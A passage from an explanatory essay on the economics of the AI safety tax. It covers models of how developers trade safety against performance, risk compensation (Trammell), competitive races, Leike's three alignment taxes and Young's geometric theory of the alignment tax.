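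On the frontier s = 1 − p², the developer's best choice gives an overall chance of avoiding catastrophe of 0.385. If a new technique cuts the risk from the developer's own AI by three quarters, the developer raises p to its maximum of 1, and the overall chance rises to 0.75. Even if a different frontier led the developer to make its own system riskier, the overall chance could not fall, because the developer could have kept its old level of usefulness and been safer. This is probably the best argument for cheaper safety, but it assumes that the developer judges the risks correctly and that rivals do not react.

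Shlegeris still thinks having a few people at AI companies implement cheap techniques could well be an important way to reduce risk. But he is less enthusiastic about this plan than he used to be, and now puts relatively more weight on getting companies to accept larger costs.

### A tax that changes with capability

A tax that is low today may rise later. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) treats the tax as the amount of safety work needed to avert the danger at each level of the technology's capability.

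Some problems need solving only once. Error-correcting codes, for instance, deal with noisy signals with very little ongoing overhead, and fire-resistant materials protect even buildings much larger than those their inventors had in mind. Other problems, such as computer security, need constant work because each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new ways in. Many problems need a major solution first and then a smaller effort that continues forever.

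Cotton-Barratt compares such problems by measuring safety and capability by the total money or labour put into each. The safety tax is then the ratio of the two. Suppose a technology is harmless until developers have spent $100 million on its capabilities. After that, it needs a $30 million research programme plus precautions costing 2% of all capability spending.

| Capability spending so far | Safety spending needed | Safety tax |
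|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $32 million | 32% |
| $1 billion | $50 million | 5% |
| $10 billion | $230 million | 2.3% |

The tax peaks at 32% and then falls towards 2%. Cotton-Barratt expects a peak in the typical case because a powerless technology needs little safety work and a mature one needs only routine precautions, but somewhere in between developers must also pay for research. He thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether the world can coordinate to pay the tax. A peak of 0.1% would be relatively easy, while one of 1,000 times capability spending would need very serious coordination. A sudden or long-lasting peak makes coordination harder, and the long-run level matters because competition eventually has time to eliminate any avoidable cost.

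This strengthens the case for cheaper safety in two ways. First, if developers in the example will pay at most 10%, they can afford safety at $1 billion of capability spending but not at $100 million, where the danger starts. Cutting the research programme from $30 million to $8 million lowers the peak to 10%, which makes the technology safe throughout. Second, most of the peak is research, which governments, charities or universities could pay for and publish, so developers would have to cover only the 2%.

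Real safety is a matter of degree, so Cotton-Barratt also draws contours showing the safety tax needed to keep risk at various levels. Where people understand a danger well, the contours lie close together, and a slightly higher tax greatly reduces the risk. For AI they may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. He expects AI's safety tax to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning better than people but not yet vastly so. By then AI may be doing much of the research, and Cotton-Barratt suggests in *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) that the order in which people develop beneficial uses of AI could matter a great deal.

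### Whether more capable developers spend more on safety

If cheaper safety makes systems safer partly by making developers better off, other improvements in their position might do the same. Shlegeris argues that this holds for the rushed reasonable developer if each further gain in its speed of progress is worth less than the one before. Making the developer more powerful in any way, even through capabilities research, would then lead it to spend more on safety.

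He adds that the effect is weaker in practice than one might expect, because advances spread between AI companies through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking. If an advance also reaches the rival the developer is rushing to stay ahead of, the lead may not grow, and the developer gets little extra time for safety work.

It also matters whether "more" means a larger amount or a larger share. Suppose that a developer has K units of resources and spends S of them on safety. Its payoff is √(K − S) + ln S, so both progress and safety spending have diminishing returns. It does best when S = 2√(K − S), which gives these choices:

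| Total resources | Spent on safety | Spent on progress | Safety tax paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 200% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 15 | 6 | 9 | 67% |
| 24 | 8 | 16 | 50% |

A larger developer spends more on safety but a smaller share of its resources. If the safety problem needs a single solution that takes 4 units, developers with 8 units or more will spend that much, but the smallest one won't. If staying safe always takes as much spending on safety as on progress, only the two smaller developers are safe. Shlegeris's argument is therefore more convincing for problems that developers can solve once than for problems that grow with the system.

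### When cheaper computing power lowers safety

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager model this growth explicitly, with companies that compete for a prize. If a company buys Xs units of computing power for safety work and Xp for performance work, it gets

p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

A and B are the productivity of safety and performance work, α and β are how quickly the results of each grow with computing power, and θ is again how much harder safety gets as performance rises. Here s is the odds that a company avoids causing a disaster, so odds of 3 mean a probability of 75%. Each company's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets the prize only if there is no disaster, and a disaster may cause everyone a further loss.

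Substituting the first equation into the second gives

s = (A/B^θ)·Xs^α·Xp^(−θβ)

Suppose a company multiplies both Xs and Xp by c. The extra safety work multiplies s by c^α, but the higher performance multiplies it by c^(−θβ). Together they multiply s by c^(α − θβ), so using more of both inputs improves safety only if α is greater than θβ.

If α = β = 0.5, safety and performance work both grow with the square root of computing power, and the critical value of θ is 1. The table shows what happens in this case when a company with a 75% probability of avoiding disaster quadruples its computing power and keeps the same split.

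| θ | Odds of avoiding disaster multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 68% |

At θ = 1.5, a company that quadruples its performance work would need eight times as much safety work to stay at 75%. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, its safety tax would double.

When computing power becomes cheaper, companies buy more of it and may also change how they divide it between safety and performance. Suppose identical companies all keep spending the same amounts of money. Everyone's performance then rises by the same factor, so nobody's chance of winning changes, and the only change is in how much safety their spending buys. Cutting the price to a quarter is therefore equivalent to multiplying A, the productivity of safety work, by 4^(α − θβ). When θ is above α/β, this factor is less than 1, so cheaper computing power has the same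 effect as worse safety technology. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager find that cheaper computing power lowers safety in exactly this case. They checked this numerically across many parameter values but did not prove it.

In this model, if safety rises whenever a price cut acts like an increase in A, it must also rise when A itself increases. For example, take two identical companies that lose nothing in a disaster except the prize, with α = β = 0.5, each starting with a 75% chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling A would raise this chance to 86% if neither company changed its spending. But both move some money from safety to performance, so it rises only to 84% if θ is 0 and 82% if θ is 1.

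Little is known about the value of θ. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager cite evidence that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they get larger, but acknowledge much less research on how safety scales than on how performance does. The value may also differ between decisions about the same product. Investing in a self-driving car's performance need not make safety much harder, since buyers demand both. But allowing the car onto city streets as well as motorways makes it more useful and harder to keep safe.

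A discount for only one company has a different effect. If it is large enough, rivals can hardly compete, and the favoured company can be as safe as it likes. A smaller discount can make things worse. The result for large discounts assumes that the prize is fixed, so the leader gains nothing from extra performance once it is sure to win. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising, and that discounts for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

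### More resources in a crowded race

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources raise the risk of disaster on one side of a critical market size and lower it on the other. Companies expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below that size and to lose when it is above, but they race even when they expect to lose. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model, explains that a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

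A much simpler race shows one way that such a reversal can happen. Suppose that each of several identical companies spends a share z of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of reaching AGI in any short period is proportional to its spending on speed, and if it gets there first, the probability of disaster is z. The winner gains 1 if there is no disaster, and every company loses 1 if there is. All of them value later gains and losses less than earlier ones. The table gives the risk of disaster once AGI arrives, before and after each company's resources increase tenfold. (At the start, a company that spent everything on speed would reach AGI at a rate equal to its discount rate.)

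| Companies | Original resources | Ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% |
| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 27% | 29% |

Each company increases z until the net gain from a little more speed, 1 − 4z, equals the value of its place in the race. With more resources, AGI arrives sooner and companies discount the outcome less, so that value moves further from zero. With one or two companies the value is positive, so extra resources give each company more to protect and it becomes more careful. With six the value is negative, because each company bears the full loss from a disaster but has only a one-in-six chance of the prize. Extra resources then make the value more negative, and the companies take more risk.

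Supporting AI companies is therefore risky unless someone also controls how many there are. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and capability.

### When the view is right

The view is strongest when a new technique moves the frontier and developers still give up about as much for safety as before. It also holds for the developers in the earlier examples when the technique reduces how much performance they lose by being safe, because the income and substitution effects then both favour safety. It fails if developers use the whole gain to improve performance. The argument also assumes that developers seek the most safety for the least sacrifice, so it is weaker where, as Shlegeris warns, they choose measures mainly to satisfy regulators or the public.

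The claim that richer or more capable developers will be safer requires much more to be true. Safety work must keep pace with performance as systems grow, competitors must be few enough that winning is worth something, and advances must not leak quickly to rivals. A cheaper safety technique can therefore be a good investment even where cheaper computing power would make AI more dangerous.

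## The view that developers spend safety gains on performance

When an activity becomes safer, people may respond by taking more risk. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that American drivers drove less carefully in response to compulsory seat belts and other safety devices, and that the rules therefore had not reduced road deaths. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" but says his critics accept that drivers respond this way and dispute only how much. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, seat belts did save lives, though more reckless driving offset part of the benefit.

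Economists call this response risk compensation. It can offset a safety gain partly, fully or more than fully. For AI, the worry is that a developer with a better safety technique will build a more capable system, or release it more widely, until the chance of disaster is as high as before. For example, training chatbots on human feedback makes them more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more powerful models than they otherwise would have.

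In an earlier example, a new technique cut the risk at any given level of performance by three quarters. A developer with payoff s·p responded by doubling performance, which kept safety at 2/3, fully offsetting the safety gain. The economist Philip Trammell has used a model of a single developer to examine when the offset is larger or smaller.

### A developer that has something to lose

In Trammell's model, people outside the company first do an amount of safety work S. The developer then chooses performance C, measured so that each unit adds the same amount to its payoff. The probability of no disaster is

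e^(−C/S)

This is the exponential frontier mentioned earlier, with C in place of p and S in place of T. The developer's payoff is C + k if there is no disaster and zero if there is one.

The constant k is the value the developer places on having no AI, compared with catastrophe. A company that counts only its profits from the system has a k of zero, because it earns nothing in either case. A company whose staff would much rather live without AI than die has a positive k. A negative k means that the developer thinks having no AI would be worse than the catastrophe. (C = 0 can also stand for the most capable system that carries no risk, so the model does not imply that every useful AI is dangerous.)

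The developer maximises e^(−C/S)·(C + k). The derivative with respect to C is e^(−C/S)·(1 − (C + k)/S), which is zero when

C = S − k

If S is below k, S − k is negative, so the developer builds nothing. Otherwise, substituting C = S − k into the first formula gives a probability of e^(−1 + k/S) that no disaster occurs.

| Safety work S | Chosen safety, k = −1 | Chosen safety, k = 0 | Chosen safety, k = 1 |
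|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

With k = 0, chosen safety stays at 1/e, or about 0.37, however much safety work others do. More safety work by others raises chosen safety when k = −1 and lowers it when k = 1. Trammell considers a positive k most plausible, so under these assumptions safety work would typically lower the safety developers choose.

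The developer stops adding performance when one more unit would raise the payoff if no disaster occurs by the same percentage as it would lower the chance of avoiding a disaster. Doubling S halves the percentage lost per unit. With k = 0, doubling C halves the percentage gained, so the two are equal again. With k = 1, part of the payoff does not grow with performance, so C has to more than double. For example, when S rises from 2 to 4, C triples from 1 to 3.

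The developer with k = 1 is still the safest of the three at every level of S. It has the most caution to give up, and its chosen safety falls toward 0.37 but never reaches it. Its expected payoff also rises with S, from 1 at S = 1 to 1.2, 1.9 and 4.1 in the later rows.

People who value the world without AI more highly than the developer does may lose from the same change. Suppose the public gains as much from performance as the developer does but values having no AI at 10 instead of 1. Its expected payoff falls from 10 at S = 1 to 6.7 at S = 2 and 6.1 at S = 4, and recovers only to 7.7 at S = 10. The developer's response harms the public because the developer has less to lose.

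### How the frontier's shape affects the offset

The direction of Trammell's result is the same for curves that aren't exponential, as long as the safety work multiplies the performance available at every level of safety by the same factor. If that factor is two, k becomes half as large relative to the performance available, so the developer chooses the level of safety it would have chosen on the old frontier if k had been halved.

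Adding k to the payoff has the same effect as including the harm h from a disaster, as in an earlier example, because s·p − h(1 − s) equals s·(p + h) minus a constant. On the frontier s = 1 − p², a developer with k = 1 therefore starts with safety of 8/9. The table shows how the developer responds when safety work multiplies the performance available at each level of safety by two or by ten, on this frontier and three others of the form s = 1 − p^n.

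| Frontier | Original safety | Performance doubled | Performance multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0.5 (bowed in) | 1 | 1 | 0.39 |
| n = 1 (straight) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| n = 2 (bowed out) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| n = 4 (sharply bowed out) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Safety work backfires on all four frontiers, but it does the least damage when the frontier is sharply bowed out. On that frontier, the developer can already build a fairly useful system at little risk, and more performance soon requires giving up a lot of safety. On the bowed-in frontier, the developer builds nothing until the technique multiplies performance by four, and then its chosen safety drops suddenly from 1 to 0.5.

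Techniques that mainly help less capable systems are less likely to backfire. Trammell recommends work that would make a moderately capable system that developers were going to deploy anyway much safer, but do less for a more capable system they are holding back. The faster safety filter in an earlier example did this by making a system with half the top performance completely safe. Such work has a limit, because a system that poses no risk cannot become safer. As performance rises from that system's level, the safety gain from any technique has to grow, at least at first.

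This advice considers only risk compensation, and Trammell notes other reasons to work on the safety of the most capable systems. For instance, if developers are already doing a lot of safety work on the systems they are about to release, outsiders' work on those systems may replace it. He calls this crowding out. It differs from risk compensation because the developer reduces its own safety work instead of increasing performance. His model leaves out crowding out by assuming that the developer does no safety work.

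### What happens at the performance ceiling

So far, the developer could always get more performance by accepting more risk. Suppose instead that performance cannot exceed 3. The table compares a developer with k = 1 and a reckless one that ignores the possibility of disaster and always builds the most capable system it can.

| Safety work S | Performance, k = 1 | Chosen safety, k = 1 | Chosen safety, reckless developer |
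|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For the developer with k = 1, safety work first makes the system less safe and then makes it safer. Once S reaches 4, the developer is at the ceiling, and all further safety work helps. But S has to reach 6 before safety is back to 0.61, and no finite amount of safety work brings it back to 1. The reckless developer is at the ceiling from the start, so it becomes safer at every step, though it is never safer than the other developer.

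Trammell thinks aviation went through both stages. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements made flying common, which led to more crashes. Later improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight, because pilots and airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

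A legal limit on performance would work like a technical ceiling. If a regulator capped performance at 1, the developer with k = 1 would still have safety of 0.61 at S = 2, but its safety would rise to 0.78 at S = 4 and 0.88 at S = 8. Trammell suggests combining safety work with such a cap.

The ceiling on performance also matters when risk rises more slowly with performance than on the exponential curve. Trammell says that his results carry over to a survival probability of S/(C + S), but they do so only in part. Once S exceeds k, the payoff on this curve keeps rising with performance, so the developer has no best choice without a ceiling. With k = 1 and a ceiling of 3, the developer builds nothing until S passes 1, then builds the most capable system possible. The survival probability falls from 1 to about 0.25 at that point, then recovers to 0.40 at S = 2 and 0.73 at S = 8.

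### When the benefits of performance level off

Each further improvement is usually worth less than the last, and a sudden ceiling is unrealistic. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) examines this case for a whole society that chooses how long to use an AI. The AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of use carries some chance of human extinction. Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption.

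Jones's model has the same mathematics as Trammell's when people's wellbeing grows with the logarithm of consumption. The value of life without AI is k = 6, and S is the growth rate, 10%, divided by the annual risk. If the annual risk is 2%, S is 5, which is below k, so society does not use the AI. If the risk is 1%, S is 10, and society uses the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, but halving the annual risk has raised the total risk of extinction from zero to 33%.

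Jones also considers a case in which wellbeing has an upper limit, and even infinite consumption would be worth only a sixth more than people's current lives. The next table applies his formulas to these two annual risks, which he describes as made up, and to three lower ones, which are also illustrative.

| Annual risk | Chosen extinction risk, logarithmic wellbeing | Chosen extinction risk, limited wellbeing |
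|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 33% | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 0.25% | 57% | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 2.6% |

With limited wellbeing, the chosen risk rises and then falls, as it did for the developer with a ceiling, but its peak is far lower. With logarithmic wellbeing, the chosen risk keeps rising. At an annual risk of 0.1%, society would accept a 61% chance of extinction in return for the equivalent of 940 years of growth at 10%. Nobody knows what that much growth would mean, so the severe results in that column depend on an assumption about benefits far outside human experience.

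Jones finds an exception to the caution in the last column. If AI also helps people live longer, that benefit does not shrink as they get richer, and they may accept large risks even when the value of consumption is limited. A developer that expects its systems to cure most diseases could therefore respond more like the society in the middle column when safety becomes easier to achieve.

Risk can rise and fall in the same way when a business adopts AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on cybersecurity. Better internal controls, such as limits on which files an AI agent can open, reduce the damage from a successful attack, and the firm responds by deploying more AI.

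Choi's equations also imply that better controls can raise the firm's expected losses from attacks. Suppose a firm has an AI capability of 4 and an organisational readiness of 5, in the model's units. If better controls cut the damage parameter from 4 to 2.25, the firm doubles its deployment. It also spends less on security relative to its deployment, so the chance of a breach rises from 25% to 33%, and expected losses rise from 8 to 12. Expected losses return to 8 only when the parameter has fallen to 0.25. The firm's profits rise throughout, but customers whose data it holds could be worse off.

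### Mistaken beliefs and slow responses

A developer acts on its beliefs about safety, which may be wrong. Some critics of Trammell's model think that AI companies and safety researchers disagree more about the size of the risk than about values. Trammell replies that this changes little if the company underestimates the risk by the same proportion everywhere. Suppose a developer with k = 1 always believes that others have done twice as much safety work as they have. It chooses C = 2S − k, and its true safety is 0.22 at S = 2, 0.17 at S = 4 and 0.15 at S = 10. These levels are much lower than the 0.61, 0.47 and 0.41 of a well-informed developer, but in both cases more safety work lowers safety.

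If a developer misjudges how much a new technique helps, the result can change direction. Suppose k is zero and safety work increases from 1 to 4. The table shows what happens when the developer judges this fourfold increase correctly, overestimates it or underestimates it.

| Increase the developer believes in | New performance | True safety before | True safety after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
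| Fourfold (correct) | 4 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Sixteenfold | 16 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

An overrated safety technique can thus be much worse than none. For example, a fix could work well on current systems but fail without warning on more capable ones. Companies would then have good evidence that it works until they came to rely on it. Trammell therefore favours safety work that people underrate. He also suggests telling developers about risks they have underestimated, for instance through evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities or behaviour. An evaluation does not make a system safer by itself, so it gives the developer no reason to take more risk unless the results are reassuring.

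The effect of outside safety work also depends on when it is done. If a developer commits to a level of performance before outsiders do the work, it cannot respond by raising performance, so the work makes the system safer. Real developers can adjust, but they need time to learn that a technique works and to build a more capable system that relies on it. Until they do, the risk is lower than before.

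The same delay makes risk compensation difficult to measure. If a researcher publishes a safety technique and no company speeds up in the following month, the researcher has learned little about what companies will do over several years. Because of this delay, and because developers are often near a performance ceiling, Trammell expects risk compensation to be partial in most cases. He expects a developer to more than offset the safety gain when it has a positive k and has chosen far less performance than it would if safety were no concern.

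### Competition for the most capable system

Competition gives companies another reason to turn safety gains into performance. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) opens with a puzzling scenario in which researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and share it with every relevant company and government. Several years later in this scenario, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

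On this view, each company uses a safety breakthrough to build a more capable system and get ahead of its rivals. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that this competition can erase the whole safety gain if companies are far from the performance ceiling, but that any safety improvement reduces risk if they have reached it.

Both results can arise in a simple race model, which is different from the web app's. Two identical companies each choose a point on the earlier frontier, s = 1 − p²/T, with performance capped at 1. They compete for a fixed prize under the same rules as in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, and the loser's system is never used.

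| Safety technology T | Performance | Chosen safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

Better technology has no effect on safety until T reaches 5, when both companies are at the ceiling. The curves in the web app have a similar shape, and Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety improvements may do nothing while a large one helps. A funder who judged a research programme by its first few results could therefore stop funding it too early.

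Companies in this race spend the whole safety gain on performance because they care about performance only relative to each other. If both can double their performance at every level of safety, each faces the same choice as before. This remains true if a disaster harms both companies. When the harm to each is as large as the prize, they choose a higher safety level, 0.89, but better technology still doesn't change it below the ceiling. In Trammell's model, by contrast, performance is valuable in itself, so enough of it can outweigh a fixed loss from disaster.

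This difference helps explain why the two models lead to different views of how likely safety work is to backfire. Trammell expects it to backfire whenever a developer with a positive k is far from the ceiling. Modeling Cooperation says that a safety improvement can raise total risk in the web app's model only if the improvement scales to all levels of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. It calls these assumptions "quite restrictive" and considers the result highly unlikely in practice. A full offset is less extreme, but it would still mean the research had made nobody safer.

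The web app also includes cases where safety research reduces risk. One involves a technique that does not scale with performance, which resembles Trammell's advice to focus on moderately capable systems. A new technique can also reduce risk if only the leading company gets it, or if a company that is behind gets it when the leader is already at the ceiling. How rivals feel about losing to each other may matter too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes this factor in its model of a race between states.

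These results are awkward for anyone choosing where to do safety research, because safety techniques help most at companies at the ceiling, which tend to be the most reckless. Companies that already hold back for safety's sake are the most likely to use a small improvement to take more risk. The ceiling could also move, because safety research may help companies develop more capable systems, as Modeling Cooperation acknowledges. In that case there would be some risk compensation even at the ceiling, though probably less than far below it.

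### Whether developers are holding back

Risk compensation can occur only if a developer has been limiting performance for the sake of safety. A company that is already building the most capable system it can cannot respond to better safety by raising performance further. One reader of Trammell's work objected that AI companies are in roughly this position and may continue at full speed until they either succeed or cause a catastrophe. If so, safety research reduces risk, and companies do not offset the gain by raising performance.

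Trammell agrees that safety concerns were not holding companies back much when he wrote. But he expects this to change if AI systems offer enormous benefits at a large risk, because a developer might then choose much less performance than it could reach. In the model with a ceiling, this change can reverse the effect of safety work. Suppose k is 1, S is 8 and the ceiling is 3. Doubling safety work raises chosen safety from 0.69 to 0.83. If new discoveries lift the ceiling to 30, the developer moves to a performance of 7 and its safety falls to 0.42. Doubling safety work then leads it to choose a performance of 15, and safety falls slightly further, to 0.39.

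The same critic accepts that companies may one day hold back, but thinks much current safety research would still be useful then. The greatest danger could come from the least worried company pressing ahead while the others wait. Research that gives everyone a similar picture of the risks would make this less likely, and the critic believes a lot of technical safety work does this, including work not designed as an evaluation. Trammell welcomes this, but sees it as a reason to make sure safety research continues to inform people about risk as well as reducing it.

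Some developers have since begun to discuss slowing down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can pause in this way, and finds that faster progress in safety makes them more likely to pause than to race. This is the opposite of risk compensation, probably because a pause ends sooner when safety catches up quickly. But both companies may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

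## The view that some safety costs nothing

The two views discussed so far assume that making a system safer always reduces its performance. A third view is that this is true of only part of the frontier. Some safety measures leave performance unchanged, and a few improve it. For example, training a chatbot on human feedback can make it both less abusive and better at following instructions.

With the axes swapped, so that performance is on the vertical axis and safety on the horizontal, the curve is flat where a developer can add safety without losing performance. It slopes upward where safety and performance rise together, and downward further along, where more safety means less performance. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the ideal case, in which aligning a system does not reduce its performance and developers have no reason to deploy an unaligned one.

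### How free safety sets a floor

Suppose a developer can reach the same top performance at any safety level from 0 to 0.5, but not beyond. If it cares about safety at all, it will choose at least 0.5, the highest level at which it can still reach top performance. Competition on performance doesn't change this, because dropping from 0.5 to 0.3 would give the developer no advantage over its rivals.

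A developer indifferent to safety could choose any level of safety in a range where performance stays flat, but where performance rises with safety, even this developer has a reason to add more. If performance rises from 0.8 at zero safety to 1 at a safety of 0.3, a developer that wants only performance will choose 0.3.

A performance ceiling creates a flat region, where a company can increase safety without losing performance. On the frontier s = 1 − p²/T with a ceiling of 1, a company at the ceiling can have any level of safety up to 1 − 1/T, depending on how well it uses the available techniques. Better safety technology raises T, which lengthens the flat region and raises the safety floor of 1 − 1/T. The table compares this floor with the choices of three kinds of developer from earlier examples.

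| Safety technology T | Floor | Payoff s·p | Fixed exchange rate, w = 1 | Two companies racing for a prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

By T = 10 all the developers are at the floor, which is why Modeling Cooperation finds that safety improvements always reduce risk at the ceiling. But a higher floor does not guarantee a safer choice. The developer with a fixed exchange rate starts well above the floor, and its safety drops from 0.75 to 0.50 when T doubles. The floor then prevents any further drop, whereas without a ceiling this developer would have chosen no safety at T = 4.

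A developer may also be able to raise performance over some range without adding any risk. Trammell's model in *Notes on risk compensation* implies that widening this range makes developers safer.

Suppose that S = 4 and k = 1, and that his exponential curve begins where the riskless stretch ends.

| Highest riskless performance | Chosen performance | Chosen safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.47 |
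| 1 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The developer's chosen performance stays at 3, so all the improvement goes into safety. Each extra unit of performance would still lower the chance of survival by the same percentage, so the developer has no new reason to seek more. By contrast, doubling S from 4 to 8 would lower safety to 0.42.

### Why a developer may stay below the floor

A developer can choose only among systems it knows how to build. A small company that has never heard of a useful technique can add less safety without losing performance than an expert could. Rivals may keep such techniques secret, and published ones may lack the code or large-scale tests a company needs to trust them. In these cases, sharing information can make systems safer even if it doesn't change how much anyone cares about safety.

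A technique that leaves performance unchanged can still take money and time. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes this distinction in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a drop in the finished system's performance. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, including researchers' time, computing power and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a sufficiently aligned system is ready.

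A developer that cares about safety even a little will adopt a technique that improves safety with no loss of performance, delay or setup cost. But a setup cost or even a short delay can deter a developer that gives safety little weight. Suppose a technique raises safety from 0.70 to 0.75 without affecting performance, but postpones the launch, which makes the system less valuable. A developer with payoff s·p will adopt the technique if the delay reduces the system's value by less than 6.7%. A developer that gives safety a tenth as much weight, and so maximises s^0.1·p, will accept a loss of only 0.7%.

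Money spent on safety could also be spent on other things. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some alignment techniques improve capabilities as well. One commenter objected that a company still pays a tax if it knows a more cost-effective way to improve capabilities. For example, a million dollars might add two points of performance if spent on alignment work and five if spent on ordinary research. The alignment work would improve both safety and performance compared with doing nothing, but it would leave performance three points lower than ordinary research would.

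The reply was that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. The floor argument depends on this stronger claim, because the frontier represents the best a developer can do with given resources.

### Young's geometric theory

In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) tries to work out how much safety can be gained without reducing capabilities, based on how a model represents information. At each layer, a language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety and capabilities correspond to directions in this space, so moving the point along the safety direction increases safety. The capability direction is the one in which the score for some ability, such as reasoning, rises fastest. The angle between the two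 directions is *a*.

Alignment training moves the point. Developers usually penalise training that takes a model too far from the original, and Young represents this as a budget B, the greatest distance the point can move. If dC is the change in capability and dS is the change in safety, the frontier is

dS = dC·cos(a) + sin(a)·√(B² − dC²)

To see why, split the move into two parts. The part along the capability direction has length dC and adds dC·cos(a) to safety. The rest of the budget, √(B² − dC²), can go at right angles to the capability direction, where each unit adds sin(a) to safety. (Both changes are distances in the model's internal space, so dS is not a change in the probability of disaster.)

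Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space of capability directions. With a single capability, τ is cos²(a). If training leaves capability unchanged, the largest possible safety gain is B·√(1 − τ), which Young calls tax-free safety.

| Change in capability | Safety gain at 60° | Safety gain at 120° |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5B | 0.50B | 1.00B |
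| 0 | 0.87B | 0.87B |
| +0.5B | 1.00B | 0.50B |
| +1.0B | 0.50B | −0.50B |

At both 60° and 120°, τ is 0.25 and the tax-free gain is 0.87B. But at 60° safety peaks when capability has risen by 0.5B, while at 120° it peaks when capability has fallen by 0.5B. The 60° frontier therefore slopes upward for a stretch, where a developer can improve both safety and capability. At 120° the developer has to give up capability to get the last 0.13B of safety.

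The tax rate doesn't reflect this difference because squaring the cosine removes its sign, but the sign strongly affects what developers choose. A developer that values the two gains equally would take 0.87B of each at 60° but only 0.5B of each at 120°. A developer that cares only about capability would spend the whole budget on it, which raises safety by 0.5B at 60° and lowers it by 0.5B at 120°. In this theory, the floor is therefore B·cos(a), not the tax-free gain. Tax-free safety doesn't reduce capability below the original model's level, but a developer could have used the same budget to increase capability.

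Young's description of the case a = 0 does not match the formula. Young calls it an unavoidable trade-off in which any gain in safety brings almost as large a loss in capability. But at a = 0 the formula becomes dS = dC, so safety and capability rise together, which is the best case for a developer that wants both. The unavoidable trade-off is at 180°, where dS = −dC. Young also derives a "negative tax", in which improving a capability makes more safety available, and this does agree with the formula.

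Young says the trade-off vanishes at 90°. A developer that only wants to preserve capability can put its whole budget into safety. But if it also wants to increase capability, both gains must come from the same budget, and a capability gain of 0.6B leaves room for a safety gain of 0.8B instead of B.

For any angle between 0° and 180°, the frontier is part of an ellipse and bows outward. If the theory is right, a developer that values these two gains at a fixed rate would respond gradually to pressure instead of jumping from one end of the frontier to the other. It might still jump if it cares about revenue or the probability of disaster instead, because neither has to be proportional to these distances.

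Most companies want to preserve many capabilities at once, which leaves less room to improve safety without losing capability. Suppose each capability is at 60° to safety and at right angles to the others. The tax-free gain is 0.87B when a company holds one capability fixed, 0.71B with two, 0.5B with three and zero with four. If the capabilities overlap, their combined tax can be less than the sum of their separate taxes.

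### Which part of the tax shrinks with model size

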